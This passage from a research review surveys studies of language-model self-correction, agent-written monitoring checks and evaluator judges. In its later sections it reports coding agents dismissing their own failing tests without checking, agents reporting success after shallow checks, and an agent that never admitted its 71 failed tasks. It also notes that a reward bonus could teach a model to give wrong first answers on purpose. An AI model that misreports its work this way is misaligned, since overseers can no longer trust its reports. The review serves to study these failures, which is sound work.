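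Weak starting prompts are also still a problem. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (Tie, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared 11 correction methods on about 100 questions from each of several datasets. Averaged over the models, Self-Refine raised accuracy on GSM8K from 86.5 to 91.7 percent, but asking for step-by-step reasoning in a single answer gave 92.0 percent. The most striking gain was on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, where Self-Refine raised accuracy from 18.6 to 40.7 percent. Guessing among GPQA's four options would give 25 percent, so the low starting score suggests a problem with the first prompt or with how the models gave their answers.

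For DeepSeek-V3, which had learned partly from a reasoning model, Tie and colleagues found little change on most tasks. They suggest that the model already corrected itself while writing its first answer. The standard test scores only finished answers, so this kind of correction shows up only as higher accuracy on the first answer.

### Detecting, locating and repairing an error

Deliberate correction can involve locating the faulty step as well as detecting and repairing the error. Li (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, tested these abilities separately on 500 of the harder GSM8K problems. Li collected each model's wrong solutions, then had the model judge whether the solution was correct in one test, and check it and fix any errors in another.

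| Model | Initial accuracy | Wrong solutions | Detected as wrong | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Chat | 94.0% | 30 | 57% | 17% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 70.4% | 148 | 10% | 29% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 66.4% | 168 | 82% | 27% |

The most accurate model repaired the smallest share of its errors. Li attributes this to stronger models making fewer but "deeper" errors, such as misunderstanding the problem, while weaker models make more arithmetic slips. GPT-3.5 classified 62 percent of its own errors as calculation errors, and DeepSeek classified 22 percent. However, these labels depend on how well the models understood their mistakes, which they often failed to repair.

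A simpler explanation is that the problems a strong model still gets wrong are the hardest ones. To separate the two explanations, an experimenter would need to give all the models the same wrong solutions. The difference may also be due to chance. DeepSeek repaired 5 of 30 errors, and the 95 percent confidence interval for its repair rate, 6 to 35 percent, includes the rates of both other models. Three models are also too few to establish a general relationship between accuracy and repair.

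Claude detected only 10 percent of its errors but corrected 29 percent. Revising only the solutions it flagged would have corrected at most 10 percent, so it must have corrected some errors by solving the problem again, without first concluding that anything was wrong. GPT-3.5's high detection rate may be weak evidence that it can tell right solutions from wrong ones. Li tested detection only on wrong solutions, so a model that called every solution wrong would have scored 100 percent.

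Li also had the models locate the faulty step and then gave them that location as a hint. The hints lowered the repair rate from 27 to 15 percent for GPT-3.5 and from 29 to 13 percent for Claude, while the number of repairs by DeepSeek rose from 5 to 8. Because the models wrote the hints themselves, many of the hints may have pointed to the wrong step.

*Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* separates detecting a wrong answer from correcting it by varying the source of the signal that an answer is wrong. A model writes its solution one step at a time. If the signal indicates that the answer is wrong, the model finds the first faulty step, discards that step and everything after it, and continues from the steps it kept. It can repeat this up to ten times. In one version the signal comes from the answer key, and in another the model checks its own answer. A third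 version also passes the model's written comments from the check to the later stages.

The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, over 540 problems in mathematics, science and commonsense reasoning.

| Model | Perfect signal | Own check | Own check, with comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B | +29 | +3.1 | −0.4 |
| Llama 8B | +31 | +1.5 | +1.5 |
| Llama 70B | +15 | +3.0 | +3.9 |
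| Qwen 7B | +17 | +1.1 | 0.0 |
| Qwen 14B | +18 | +2.2 | +1.9 |
| Qwen 32B | +15 | +1.5 | +3.7 |
| gpt-oss-20B | +21 | +8.1 | +15.9 |
| gpt-oss-120B | +19 | +12.0 | +22.2 |

For the six Llama and Qwen models, most of the gain disappeared when they had to detect errors themselves. The first column may overstate how much they could repair, because half of the six problem sets are multiple choice, where a perfect signal and ten attempts would help a guesser a great deal. But Llama 3B also improved from 21 to 49 percent on difficult mathematics problems with open answers, while a majority vote among ten samples reached only 29 percent. No experiment gave the model the same perfect signal but made it start over each time, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from locating the error and how much from having more attempts.

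The gpt-oss models appear to be an exception, but their first answers were unusually weak. The experimenters had them skip their normal private reasoning before answering, so that all the reasoning would be visible. The larger model used about 530 tokens (words or pieces of words) for a first answer and about 10,200 per problem for checking. After checking, its accuracy on problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from 28 to 83 percent. Self-Refine, which doesn't locate errors by step, raised it to 78 percent. Much of the gain may therefore come from letting the model think at length, which it would normally do before its first answer.

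Across all rounds of one version, repeated checking corrected 10.8 percent of the models' wrong answers but also made 3.9 percent of their right answers wrong. If these rates stayed constant, revision would help a model whose initial accuracy was below about 73 percent and harm a more accurate one. The checks also became worse at recognizing right answers over successive rounds. One reason is that accepted answers leave the process, so the right answers that remain are the ones the model tends to misjudge.

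Finding the right step seems to matter. When a model cut its solution at or before the first error, it reached a right answer 2.7 times as often as when it cut too late and kept the error. The researchers identified the first error from the combined judgments of three Claude models, which are an inexact reference. Errors that are easy to locate may also be easier to repair, so the difference might not come entirely from where the model cut.

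Models sometimes fail to correct their answers even when they are given the right one. In *More Yap Less Meaning* (Igitkhanian and Arakelyan, 2026), models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters were given their own wrong solution and the correct answer. They wrote a hint that was not allowed to reveal the answer, then retried the question with the hint. Accuracy rose by an average of only 4.4 points. Some of this gain might have come from simply trying again, since the models retried only questions they had got wrong. Longer hints tended to go with smaller gains, and many of them contained repetition or invented continuations of the problem.

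### The same error in the model's own words or another's

A model may also treat an error differently depending on who appears to have made it. In 2025 Ken Tsui described a "blind spot" in which models corrected errors in outside text but overlooked the same errors in their own output. Adding the word "Wait" made them correct themselves more often, and Tsui traced the problem to a shortage of self-correction examples in training data.

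In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) tested whether the label on the text could explain the difference. They inserted a false statement, such as 5 × 16 = 96, into a model's reasoning and kept 30 tasks for each model in which the model continued without correcting the error. They then asked the model to check its reasoning. In some versions, they also repeated the false statement verbatim as a user message, a tool output or an entry in the system's memory. Another model judged whether the response explicitly identified the statement as wrong.

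Llama 3.3 70B never identified the error in the mathematics tasks when it appeared only in the model's own reasoning. Adding a copy of the error labelled as memory raised the rate to 87 percent, and raised Qwen2.5-72B's rate from 17 to 70 percent. In 10 of 12 combinations of model and task, at least one label attributing the copy to a source outside the model's reasoning produced a significant increase. A second copy inside Qwen's own reasoning raised its rate by only 7 points, which was not significant, so repetition doesn't explain the increases.

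But the final answers did not improve correspondingly. Without the memory label, Llama never identified the error but still reached the right final answer in 70 percent of the tasks, compared with 57 percent with the label. Qwen's accuracy rose from 77 to 80 percent. None of the changes in final accuracy was statistically significant, though with 30 tasks per model the test could have missed moderate ones. The models had often recalculated the value correctly without mentioning the mistake. Counting only explicit corrections would therefore underestimate how often a model repairs its work, and counting only right answers would miss how rarely it reports an error.

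In a separate test on tasks that Qwen could solve, the label did affect the answer. When a false statement appeared in its own reasoning, Qwen adopted it about 83 percent of the time, compared with at most 3 percent when the same statement was labeled as coming from an outside source. A model may be more likely to build on an error because the error appears in its own reasoning.

These experiments used inserted errors, which may be easier to recognize than mistakes caused by a model's own misunderstanding. The effect also seems weaker in models trained to reason at length. The reasoning model gpt-oss-20B already identified 77 percent of the errors in its own reasoning, and in a small check DeepSeek-R1 identified all of its own.

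### Why imitating corrections fails

An obvious way to teach self-correction is to train a model on examples of it. Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, using Gemini 1.5 Flash and the MATH competition problems. They used transcripts in which the model had corrected its own wrong first answer, and they also made examples by pairing a wrong answer with a separate right answer to the same problem. They then tried adding examples in which both answers were right. The last row of the table shows their method, SCoRe, which uses reinforcement learning instead.

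| Training | First answer right | Revised answer right | Wrong to right, share of all problems | Right to wrong, share of all problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | 4.6% | 15.8% |
| Successful corrections | 55.4% | 41.2% | 5.4% | 19.6% |
| Successful corrections, plus right answers kept | 53.6% | 54.0% | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| Wrong answers paired with right ones | 52.4% | 54.2% | 5.4% | 3.6% |
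| Paired answers, plus right answers kept | 55.0% | 55.0% | 0% | 0% |
| SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 5.8% | 1.4% |

Examples of successful corrections all start with a wrong answer, so they never show a model when to leave an answer alone. After training on them, the model changed even more right answers to wrong ones than before. Adding examples in which a right answer was kept reduced this problem, but with the paired answers the effect was too strong, and revision no longer changed any result.

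The examples also come from the model as it was before training. As the model learns, it makes different mistakes, for which the examples are less useful. Kumar and colleagues found that during training on the paired answers, the model became better at correcting a fixed set of old first answers but worse at correcting its own new ones.

Ordinary reinforcement learning avoids the outdated examples because the model practises on its current mistakes. But if the reward depends on the final answer, a model can earn it by improving its first answer and then repeating it. This works as well on the training problems as learning to revise does, and Kumar and colleagues found that models quickly settled on it. Both answers became more accurate, but the difference in accuracy between them didn't grow.

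### How SCoRe trains revision

SCoRe trains a model in two stages. The first stage rewards only the model's second answer and uses a penalty to keep its first answer close to what the original model would have written. Since the model can't gain much by improving its first answer, it has to learn to make the second one better than the first.

In the second stage, both answers earn a reward of 1 if they are right and 0 if they are wrong. The second answer also earns a bonus for progress:

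bonus = α × (reward for second answer − reward for first answer)

If α is 10, the reward for the second answer is 1 + 10 = 11 for correcting a wrong answer, 1 for keeping a right answer, 0 for leaving a wrong answer wrong, and −10 for changing a right answer to a wrong one. The answer key determines these rewards during training, but the model doesn't have access to it in the test.

After this training, revision raised the model's accuracy on MATH by 4.4 points, whereas it had lowered the original model's accuracy by 11.2 points. Of this 15.6-point improvement, 14.4 points came from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones, and only 1.2 came from correcting more wrong answers. On the 500 test problems, the trained model corrected 29 wrong answers and changed 7 right answers to wrong ones.

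Repair improved more on HumanEval, a set of programming problems. The share of problems going from wrong to right rose from 7.9 to 15.2 percent, and revision raised accuracy by 12.2 points, compared with 3.0 points for the original model.

A progress bonus could also teach a model to give wrong first answers so that it can correct them, which would lower the accuracy of first answers. That accuracy rose from 52.6 to 60.0 percent on MATH and fell from 53.7 to 52.4 percent on HumanEval, a drop far too small to explain the gain from revision.

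Both stages contributed to the result. Without the first stage, revision gained 2.2 points on MATH instead of 4.4, and without the progress bonus it gained 2.6. A model trained only to give a good single answer scored 61.8 percent on its first attempt, slightly better than SCoRe, but lost 2.4 points when it revised.

Kumar and colleagues also compared revision with repeated sampling, which Stav and colleagues did not do. With 32 solutions per problem, a majority vote among independent answers raised accuracy by 7.4 points. When half of the solutions were first answers and the other half were revisions of them, the vote raised accuracy by 10.5 points. For this trained model, revision therefore improved accuracy more than the same number of additional attempts.

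### What later training methods achieved

Several later methods train checking as a separate skill. *Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026) reviews two from 2025. S²R first trains a model on examples of checking and revising, then applies reinforcement learning to both the final answers and the steps. SPOC trains a model to alternate between solving and verifying, so it corrects itself without a separate request. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) credits S²R with showing that reinforcement learning, not imitation, makes self-correction usable.

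*MM-ReCoder* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to train models to correct the code they generate from images of charts. *Self-Review Reinforcement Learning (SRRL) with Cross-Episode Memory and Policy Distillation* (2026) has a model review a failed first attempt and use the review in a second. To make the benefit last, it then trains the model to give the improved answer directly. With two small models on GSM8K, this method earned higher rewards than standard reinforcement learning. Because the method starts a review only after a failure, the result shows that models can learn from being told they are wrong, which is easier than detecting the error themselves.

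Abbasloo and Cheng (2026) make the most detailed comparison with SCoRe in *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back*. They retrained SCoRe on two open models and compared it with their own method, Self-Disagreement, in which a model answers a question and then argues against its answer as strongly as it can, even if the answer seems right. The model then decides whether the argument holds before answering again. Training rewards right answers and right decisions, and penalizes giving up a right answer or rejecting a valid correction.

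The table gives the average accuracy of Qwen3-8B on nine benchmarks, before and after the model argued against itself.

| Training | First answer | After self-critique | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 50.0% | −3.3 |
| Reinforcement learning on single answers | 54.1% | 50.1% | −4.0 |
| SCoRe | 55.3% | 53.2% | −2.1 |
| Self-Disagreement | 55.6% | 55.9% | +0.3 |

Self-Disagreement had the highest final accuracy, but almost none of it came from revision. The method mainly kept the model from changing right answers to wrong ones. The other model, Gemma-2 9B, showed the same pattern. Self-critique lowered its accuracy from 27.0 to 19.9 percent before training and raised it from 36.9 to 37.8 percent afterwards. SCoRe's loss in this test is consistent with its earlier gains, because its training included only a request to look for errors, not opposing arguments.

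Abbasloo and Cheng also had 16 other models supply opposing answers, which let them separate improvements in judging answers from improvements in correcting them. When Qwen's first answer was right and the opposing one wrong, Self-Disagreement training raised the share of right final answers from 53 to 89 percent. When Qwen was wrong and the opposing answer right, the share fell from 84 to 53 percent, so the trained model also rejected more valid corrections. When both answers were wrong, the model had to find the right one itself, which it did 3.5 percent of the time before training and 4.3 percent afterwards.

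## Do agents notice the failures they are able to repair?

Agents often overlook failures they can repair. In several experiments from 2026, they missed many of their own failures on long tasks but could repair a large share of those once something outside the agent prompted them to look. An unnoticed failure can do more harm on a long task than in a single answer, because an agent working alone may build on it for days. Two of the experiments, which compared the agent's own verdict with an independent outcome, point to different causes: checks that examine the wrong things, and an evaluator that can't see the result.

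### Programs that run unattended

*Blind to What They Can Fix* (Cao, Deng and Kersting, 2026) studies agents that write a program for a recurring task, which then runs without them. The agent improves the program by running it, studying its failures and revising the code, and keeps a new version only if it performs better. The five tasks were the arcade games Seaquest and Kangaroo, the survival game Craftax, adding and removing servers for a simulated online service, and compiling a daily report from the simulated apps of AppWorld, a test suite for agents. OpenAI's coding agent Codex wrote the programs in the main experiments.

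In some program formats, the agent also had to state the assumption behind each rule and write a check that tests it at every step. The check can confirm the assumption, contradict it or give no verdict. In most of the tasks, the check raises an alarm once there are at least three contradictions and they outnumber the confirmations.

The researchers then froze each program and changed its environment. In one changed version of Seaquest, the divers that the player's submarine has to rescue swim away from it. AI sessions that had seen neither the programs nor their results wrote all but nine of the changes.

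An independent evaluator scored ten episodes under each change. If *J*₀ is the program's average score before the change and *J*₁ its average score afterwards, the program has failed when

*J*₁ < ½ *J*₀

A program that normally completes 3.6 rescues per episode counts as failing if it drops below 1.8. Its checks count as missing the failure if they raise an alarm in fewer than five of the ten episodes.

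To find out which failures were repairable, the researchers called the agent that had written the program, whether or not there had been an alarm. They didn't tell it what had changed, but it could run the program in the new environment and revise it. A repair succeeded if the revised program scored at least ½ *J*₀. The main measure combines the two results:

detection gap = (failures that the checks missed and the agent then repaired) / (all failures)

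If ten changes each make a program fail, and its checks miss six of these failures but the agent repairs five of those six, the gap is five out of ten, or 50 percent.

### Missed failures and needless alarms

Two outside monitors serve as a comparison for the programs' own checks. The *outcome rule* raises an alarm when success in an episode falls below half the program's normal average. The *general monitor* learns the usual ranges of many recorded quantities from 20 normal runs and raises an alarm when a run goes outside those ranges.

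The first number in the table is the percentage of failures missed, and the second is the percentage of needless alarms, meaning alarms raised under changes that the program handled.

| Task | Failures | Program's own checks | Outcome rule | General monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seaquest | 168 | 52 / 23 | 7 / 11 | 5 / 69 |
| Kangaroo | 22 | 55 / 8 | 9 / 0 | 18 / 58 |
| Servers | 25 | 64 / 13 | 8 / 0 | 0 / 52 |
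| AppWorld | 28 | 89 / 0 | – | 61 / 40 |
| Craftax | 8 | 0 / 32 | 25 / 7 | 0 / 100 |

The programs' own checks missed more than half of the failures in every task except Craftax. The general monitor missed far fewer in three of the tasks, but it reacted to almost any change, harmful or not. In Craftax it was useless, because it raised an alarm on 68 percent of the days when nothing had changed.

The outcome rule's low miss rate is unsurprising, because the rule is almost the same as the definition of failure. The programs could have applied it themselves in every task except AppWorld, where a program can't observe whether its report is correct. But Codex did not write such a rule under the standard instructions.

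The exact percentages are uncertain because a few changes caused most of the failures. When the researchers allowed for this, the 95 percent interval for the miss rate of the agents' own checks ran from 32 to 71 percent in Seaquest and from 13 to 91 percent in Kangaroo. The whole interval was above 50 percent only in AppWorld.

Another weakness of the AppWorld result is that the researchers changed the definition of failure after seeing data. They first counted a failure when the number of correct fields in the report halved, but this produced no failures. The second criterion counted a day as failed unless the whole report was correct, but included a change only if some program had a fully correct day under that change. This gave 18 failures, below the minimum of 20 they had set in advance. The final criterion kept the strict scoring and included all 12 changes. The researchers then registered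 this criterion and repeated the experiment with 16 new Codex programs, whose checks missed 95 percent of 112 failures. Under the second criterion, the new programs' checks still missed 88 percent of 32 failures, so the last change of definition doesn't explain the result.

### What happened when someone called the agent

Codex repaired nearly all the failures that had raised no alarm: 69 of 77 in Seaquest, all 37 in the server task and all 55 in AppWorld. These counts include programs that had no checks. For programs with checks, the detection gap was 48, 64 and 89 percent in the three tasks. Repaired Seaquest programs rose from 5 to 81 percent of their original performance. It made no difference whether Codex received a report, a bare alert or no information when called.

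Three changes caused 102 of the 107 failures in the Seaquest part of the study, so the repairs there cover little variety. The ability to repair also depended on the model. In the server task, most repairs by two weaker models, Mistral-Medium-3.5 and gemma-4-31B, failed, so their gap was only about 10 percent and better alarms would not have helped them much.

Cao and colleagues estimated how much missed failures reduce task success by replaying recorded results as ten-day deployments in which the environment changed before the fourth day. They measured total task success as a share of what the program would have achieved without the change. In Seaquest, this share was 0.35 if nobody called the agent, 0.46 if the program's own checks called it, 0.81 if the general monitor called it, and 0.86 if it was called on the day of the change. Replacing the real agent with a perfect repairer, still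 called by the program's own checks, raised the share by only 0.01.

Some of this loss came from false alarms. Each deployment allowed a single repair session, and in 24 of 61 cases the program's own checks had used it up before anything changed. If these early alarms did not use up the session, the checks would reach 0.60, still well below the general monitor's result.

### Why the checks missed so much

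One Seaquest program checked that reaching a diver added one to the number of divers on board. Once the divers swam away, the submarine never reached one, so the check never produced a result. Rescues fell from 3.6 per episode to zero, but the program raised no alarm in any of the ten episodes. The assumption behind the check was still true, but the program did not check whether chasing divers led to reaching them.

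To test whether such omissions explained the misses, Cao and colleagues left the programs unchanged and added statistics from the run records to their checks. When they chose statistics that they knew the change affected, misses in Seaquest fell from 52 to 4 percent. Adding the same number of unrelated statistics left misses at 50 percent. Adding 32 randomly chosen statistics also reduced misses to 4 percent, so the records contained plenty of evidence that the original checks didn't use. The experiment doesn't show that an agent would have found this evidence itself, because the researchers supplied the statistics and their normal ranges.

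A second experiment addressed that question by changing the instructions. The standard Seaquest instructions described the checks as part of the program and didn't mention that the program would later run alone. The researchers added a paragraph explaining that only a broken check could call the agent back. Among new Codex programs, misses fell from 69 to 6 percent in Seaquest and from 95 to 0 percent in AppWorld.

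All 16 of the new Seaquest programs included a deadline for making progress, such as delivering a full load of divers within a certain time. Without these deadlines, the programs would have missed 70 percent of their failures, so their other checks were no better than before. The deadlines also raised false alarms from 6 to 10 percent of unchanged episodes. In AppWorld, where the programs had no way to check whether the report was right, Codex compared different ways of obtaining the same information. For example, it checked that a filtered request returned the same entries as filtering the full list. This test for contradictions worked because the changes made the app return inconsistent answers.

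The same paragraph did little for three open models in AppWorld.

| Model | Failures missed, standard instructions | Failures missed, purpose stated |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | 95% | 0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 94% | 84% |
| Mistral-Medium-3.5 | 51% | 87% |
| gemma-4-31B | 86% | 100% |

Mistral's 51 percent is misleadingly low, because half of its standard programs raised an alarm every day.

Cao and colleagues predicted that Codex would still miss at least 30 percent of failures in Seaquest and at least half in AppWorld after learning what the checks were for. Both predictions failed, which changes how to interpret the main result. Codex could write good alarms but didn't until it knew why they mattered. The researchers registered 120 predictions, of which 69 held and 36 failed. One of the failed predictions was that a language model reading daily summaries would make a good alarm for the server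 task. The model called the agent before anything had changed in 57 percent of deployments.

Asking Codex to be thorough did not work as well as explaining the purpose. When the researchers told Codex to monitor every kind of object and the range of every number, the resulting monitors missed no failures but raised an alarm in 99.8 percent of unchanged episodes.

### Agents that stay with their work

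No model monitored these programs as they ran, so an agent that keeps working on its own code might do better. *FeatureArc* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with ten coding agents on 73 software features, each built in 2 to 10 stages. Hidden tests scored every stage, but the agents never saw the results and had to build on their own earlier code.

In 94.9 percent of the stages that followed a failed one, the agent never noticed the earlier error. It noticed the error in 50 stages and repaired it in 34 of them. The errors it noticed may have been the easiest to fix, so the share of overlooked errors it could have repaired could be lower than two thirds. Cao and colleagues avoided this problem by calling the agent for every failure.

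The agents tested their work, but passing their own tests was a weak sign that the work was correct. Of the stages that ended with the agent's own tests passing, 52.7 percent passed the hidden tests, compared with 50.4 percent of all stages. Some of the agents' tests covered every requirement but expected the wrong result. In 321 of the 367 stages where their own tests failed, the agents dismissed the failure as unrelated to their changes or older than them. They had checked this by running the same test on the earlier code in only 23 of those 321 stages. *Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) likewise found that failing agents often stopped early and reported success after checking their work only against their own expectations.

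Agents can complete tasks without noticing their mistakes, and noticing a mistake does not ensure success. According to *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026), in 76 percent of cases software agents' reasoning showed no sign that they had noticed the error, yet they solved 72 percent of tasks because failing tests and error messages revealed their mistakes. Agents that operate a computer through its screen usually noticed their mistakes but solved only 19 percent of tasks because they had less feedback to check their fixes against.

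A more capable agent isn't necessarily more willing to report failure. In *CURA* (2026), the weaker of two computer-use agents declared failure 142 times in 361 tasks. The stronger one never did, although it failed 71 tasks. When the stronger agent claimed success, it was right 80.7 percent of the time, compared with 44.9 percent for the weaker agent.

### A result the agent can't measure

Park and Choi studied a task in which the agent can't measure the results of its work on its own. The agent edits a website's landing page, sign-up steps and marketing text to attract more sign-ups. A simulator calculates the number of sign-ups from four features: whether there is a clear sign-up button, the page size, the number of steps and the text length. It reuses the same random numbers for every version within a run, so luck can't make a harmful change look helpful.

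The simulator serves as the oracle and runs on a separate network. To check that the agent couldn't reach that network, the experimenters placed a secret string there. Before each run, they confirmed that they could fetch the string and that the agent could not, even with the exact address. They also searched the agent's output for the string after every change and never found it.

They compared three evaluators, each of which decided whether to keep or undo the agent's changes:

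- **The agent itself.** A change stays if the agent says it is an improvement.
- **A judge.** A stronger model reads the complete files, the latest edits and its own earlier verdicts, but not the sign-up count. Its instructions tell it to demand evidence and to reject by default.
- **The oracle.** A change stays only if sign-ups rise. The agent then learns how much the change altered them and how many the site now gets.

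Each evaluator controlled three runs of six changes. The site started with an average of 33.3 sign-ups. The agent called all 54 changes improvements, but 56 percent of them had no effect or reduced sign-ups.

| Evaluator | Unhelpful changes kept | Helpful changes kept | Highest average sign-ups | Final average sign-ups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent itself | 100% | 100% | 95.0 | 76.7 |
| Judge | 40% | 63% | 100.0 | 86.7 |
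| Oracle | 0% | 100% | 113.0 | 113.0 |

The oracle's perfect record follows from its rule, so only the other two evaluators' results are informative. In one run under the agent's own control, three changes raised sign-ups from 33 to 104. The agent then added customer praise and an email field to the landing page, and sign-ups fell to 91.

The judge approved a restyled page header that reduced sign-ups by 23 and rejected two changes that would have added 15 and 16. Park and Choi describe its decisions as effectively unrelated to whether a change helped, but it kept five of the eight helpful changes and only four of the ten unhelpful ones, which hints at some skill. The sample is too small to tell, since keeping nine of the 18 changes at random would do at least this well about a third of the time.

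The researchers then gave the same judge a control task in which success meant meeting five written requirements, such as including an email field and using 40 to 80 words of text. The judge could check these in the files, and it made no mistakes. This supports their explanation that the judge had failed earlier because the evidence of success wasn't in anything it could read. But the control task was also much easier, because the judge only had to check a list rather than predict how visitors would respond. The agent's own verdict was still useless on this task, since half of the changes it accepted brought the page no closer to the requirements.

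In another variation, the agent learned only whether the oracle had kept a change, not how many sign-ups the site received. The final average was 110.0, close to the 113.0 with full information. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from the oracle discarding bad changes rather than from the agent correcting itself.

This is a small pilot by two independent researchers, with one agent model, one judge model and simulated users. How often an attractive change backfires depends on the formula they gave the simulator. The simulator also counted removing email verification as an improvement, although on a real site this could let in fake accounts. Park and Choi also changed their definition of an error. Their draft plan counted an accepted change as an error only if its effect was exactly zero. None of the evaluators made an error by that definition, because the bad changes they accepted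 all did harm. Park and Choi disclose the change and report both versions.

### Are the two explanations the same?

Cao and colleagues blame what the checks examine, while Park and Choi blame what the evaluator can see. A standard limit from statistics, which Cao and colleagues cite, seems at first to cover both:

detection rate ≤ false-alarm rate + *D*

Here *D* measures how much the distribution of examined evidence differs between failing and working runs, from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). Suppose the diver check records only contradictions, and there are none before or after the change. Then *D* is 0, and no alarm rule based on this record can flag a larger share of failing runs than of working runs. If the program also records confirmations, their disappearance reveals the failure.

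The limit doesn't explain the judge's mistakes, however. Within a run, the website's files fully determine the number of sign-ups, and the judge read all of them. *D* is therefore 1, and perfect detection was possible in principle. The judge could work out the size of the page and the length of the text but not how much each mattered, and it never received the results of earlier changes.

The two explanations therefore call for different remedies. The Seaquest programs needed to look at something already in their records, and Codex did this once it knew the purpose. A similar omission appears in *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026), where an agent returned a purchase, received a forged confirmation and declared the task finished without opening the order's status page. Rereading the website's files more carefully would not have been enough.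 Even the cross-checks that worked in AppWorld would have found no fault, because a page can be unattractive without any inconsistency in its code.

Neither explanation accounts for the open models in AppWorld, which had the same access and instructions as Codex but still missed most failures. Some evaluators evidently can't use the evidence available to them. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, found a similar problem in language models that judged whether customer-service agents had completed their tasks. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, no judge scored above 0.65, even with the full task specification. A simple classifier based on word frequencies reached 0.83 on tasks it hadn't seen. The transcripts therefore contained usable evidence, but the classifier had learned to recognize it from runs labelled with their real outcomes. The judges had no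 such training and tended to judge a task complete when the agent's closing message was confident.

Outcomes may also help an agent find faults in its own methods. In *Organon*, Ahmed, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that searches for better programs and receives an official score after every attempt. In one task, the agent discovered that its rule for keeping the best candidates was keeping the five weakest, and it corrected the rule. The winning program descended from a candidate that the faulty rule had discarded. The researchers didn't run the agent without the scores, so it is unclear how much the scores contributed to the discovery.

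## How can scores rise without any correction?

A score can rise because the feedback narrows down the answer, because the experimenter picked unusually bad first estimates, or because the system had more attempts. None of this requires the system to recognize or repair a mistake. The usual control is to put something that can't correct itself through the same procedure and measure how much its score rises.

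### Feedback that gives away the answer

Suppose an experimenter asks 100 yes-or-no questions and says "wrong, try again" after every mistake. Someone guessing at random gets about 50 right at first and then switches the other answers, so accuracy rises from about 50 to 100 percent. No system can score higher than that after the same feedback, so this design can't show that a system is able to repair its errors.

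Feedback on the direction of an error can reveal a numerical value almost as quickly. If values lie between −1 and +1, a guesser can start at 0 and move to the middle of the remaining range after each "too high" or "too low" message. The largest possible error halves with each message, from 1 to about 0.03 after five.

Questions with open answers have no fixed guessing rate, so the control is the same system starting from scratch each time the experimenter reports a mistake. A model that solves a problem in 20 percent of independent attempts has an 89 percent chance of solving it at least once in ten attempts. Repeated attempts can therefore raise the score without any correction, and Huang and colleagues made this kind of objection to methods that used the answer key to decide when to stop.

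Giving two methods the same feedback can also help show whether the feedback alone explains a gain. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* compares its step-by-step method with one in which the model receives its solution as continuous text and quotes the faulty passage. Both methods start from the same first answers and get the same perfect feedback. The step-by-step method corrected 34 percent more solutions, a difference that the feedback alone can't explain.

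### Picking out the worst estimates

Experimenters often ask a system to revise only its worst estimates. Those estimates tend to improve even if the system learns nothing, an effect called *regression to the mean*. Suppose a system's estimates are right on average but have random, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.2. The experimenter selects the estimates that are off by more than 0.3 and has the system estimate the same items again, with new random errors.

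| Items | Share of all items | Mean absolute error, first estimate | Mean absolute error, fresh estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off by more than 0.3 at first | 13% | 0.39 | 0.16 |
| All others | 87% | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| All items | 100% | 0.16 | 0.16 |

The selected estimates seem to improve greatly, with 87 percent now within 0.3 of the true value, but the others get worse by just enough to leave the overall error unchanged. The experimenter can detect this effect by including the unselected items and having the system estimate everything again without asking for a revision.

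The second control also shows how much of the error is persistent. If half of the variance comes from mistakes that the system repeats every time, re-estimating the selected values still leaves them off by 0.19 on average in their original direction. A request for revision produces a correction only if it brings that average below 0.19.

The reference values may contain random error even if the network always gives the same estimate for a position. If an experimenter measures values with rollouts, an unlucky batch of games can make an accurate estimate look wrong. A new batch after the revision will then probably agree better with the estimate, even if the estimate hasn't changed. The experimenter can control for this by also comparing the original estimate with the new batch.

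Tests like Li's, which collect a model's wrong answers and then ask it to fix them, select items in the same way, so a second attempt will get some of them right by luck alone.

### More computation

A model that answers, reviews its answer and then writes a new one uses three calls, so the fair comparison is a majority vote among three first answers. If a model has a 60 percent chance of answering each yes-or-no question correctly, a vote among three independent answers is right 64.8 percent of the time, and a vote among nine is right 73.3 percent of the time. A revision method that raised accuracy from 60 to 64 percent would do slightly worse than the three-answer vote.

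Voting can lower accuracy. If each answer has a 40 percent chance of being right, a vote among three has only a 35.2 percent chance. Most tests mix easy and hard questions, so the experimenter can't work out the vote's result from the average accuracy and has to run it. The number of calls can also be a misleading measure of computation when some calls are much longer than others. The larger gpt-oss model's checks, for instance, used enough tokens for a vote among about twenty first answers.

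*A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (Lu, 2026) shows how much the choice of comparison matters. In its experiments, a learner works out a hidden yes-or-no rule by questioning a teacher, and a program decides the order of the questions. Lu measured the share of possible inputs whose answers the learner can already be sure of, averaged over the questioning. Halfway through a series of tasks, Lu changed which inputs were common.

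After the change, a program that kept revising itself averaged 50 percent, and a fixed program averaged 9 percent. A program that searched just as much on each task but started afresh every time reached 45 percent. Most of the advantage therefore came from searching again, and only about 4 points came from building on earlier revisions. A simple rule that chose each question from the current sample scored highest, at 53 percent, with 768 looks at sample inputs per task instead of 49,920.

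### Random rewards as a placebo

Training needs a similar control, because a model can improve even when its rewards carry no information about which answers are right. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) showed this with Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The model was trained with GRPO, which samples several answers to each problem and makes those with above-average rewards more likely. Before training, it solved 49.4 percent of MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems.

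| What earned a reward | Gain on MATH-500, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's majority answer | 27.1 |
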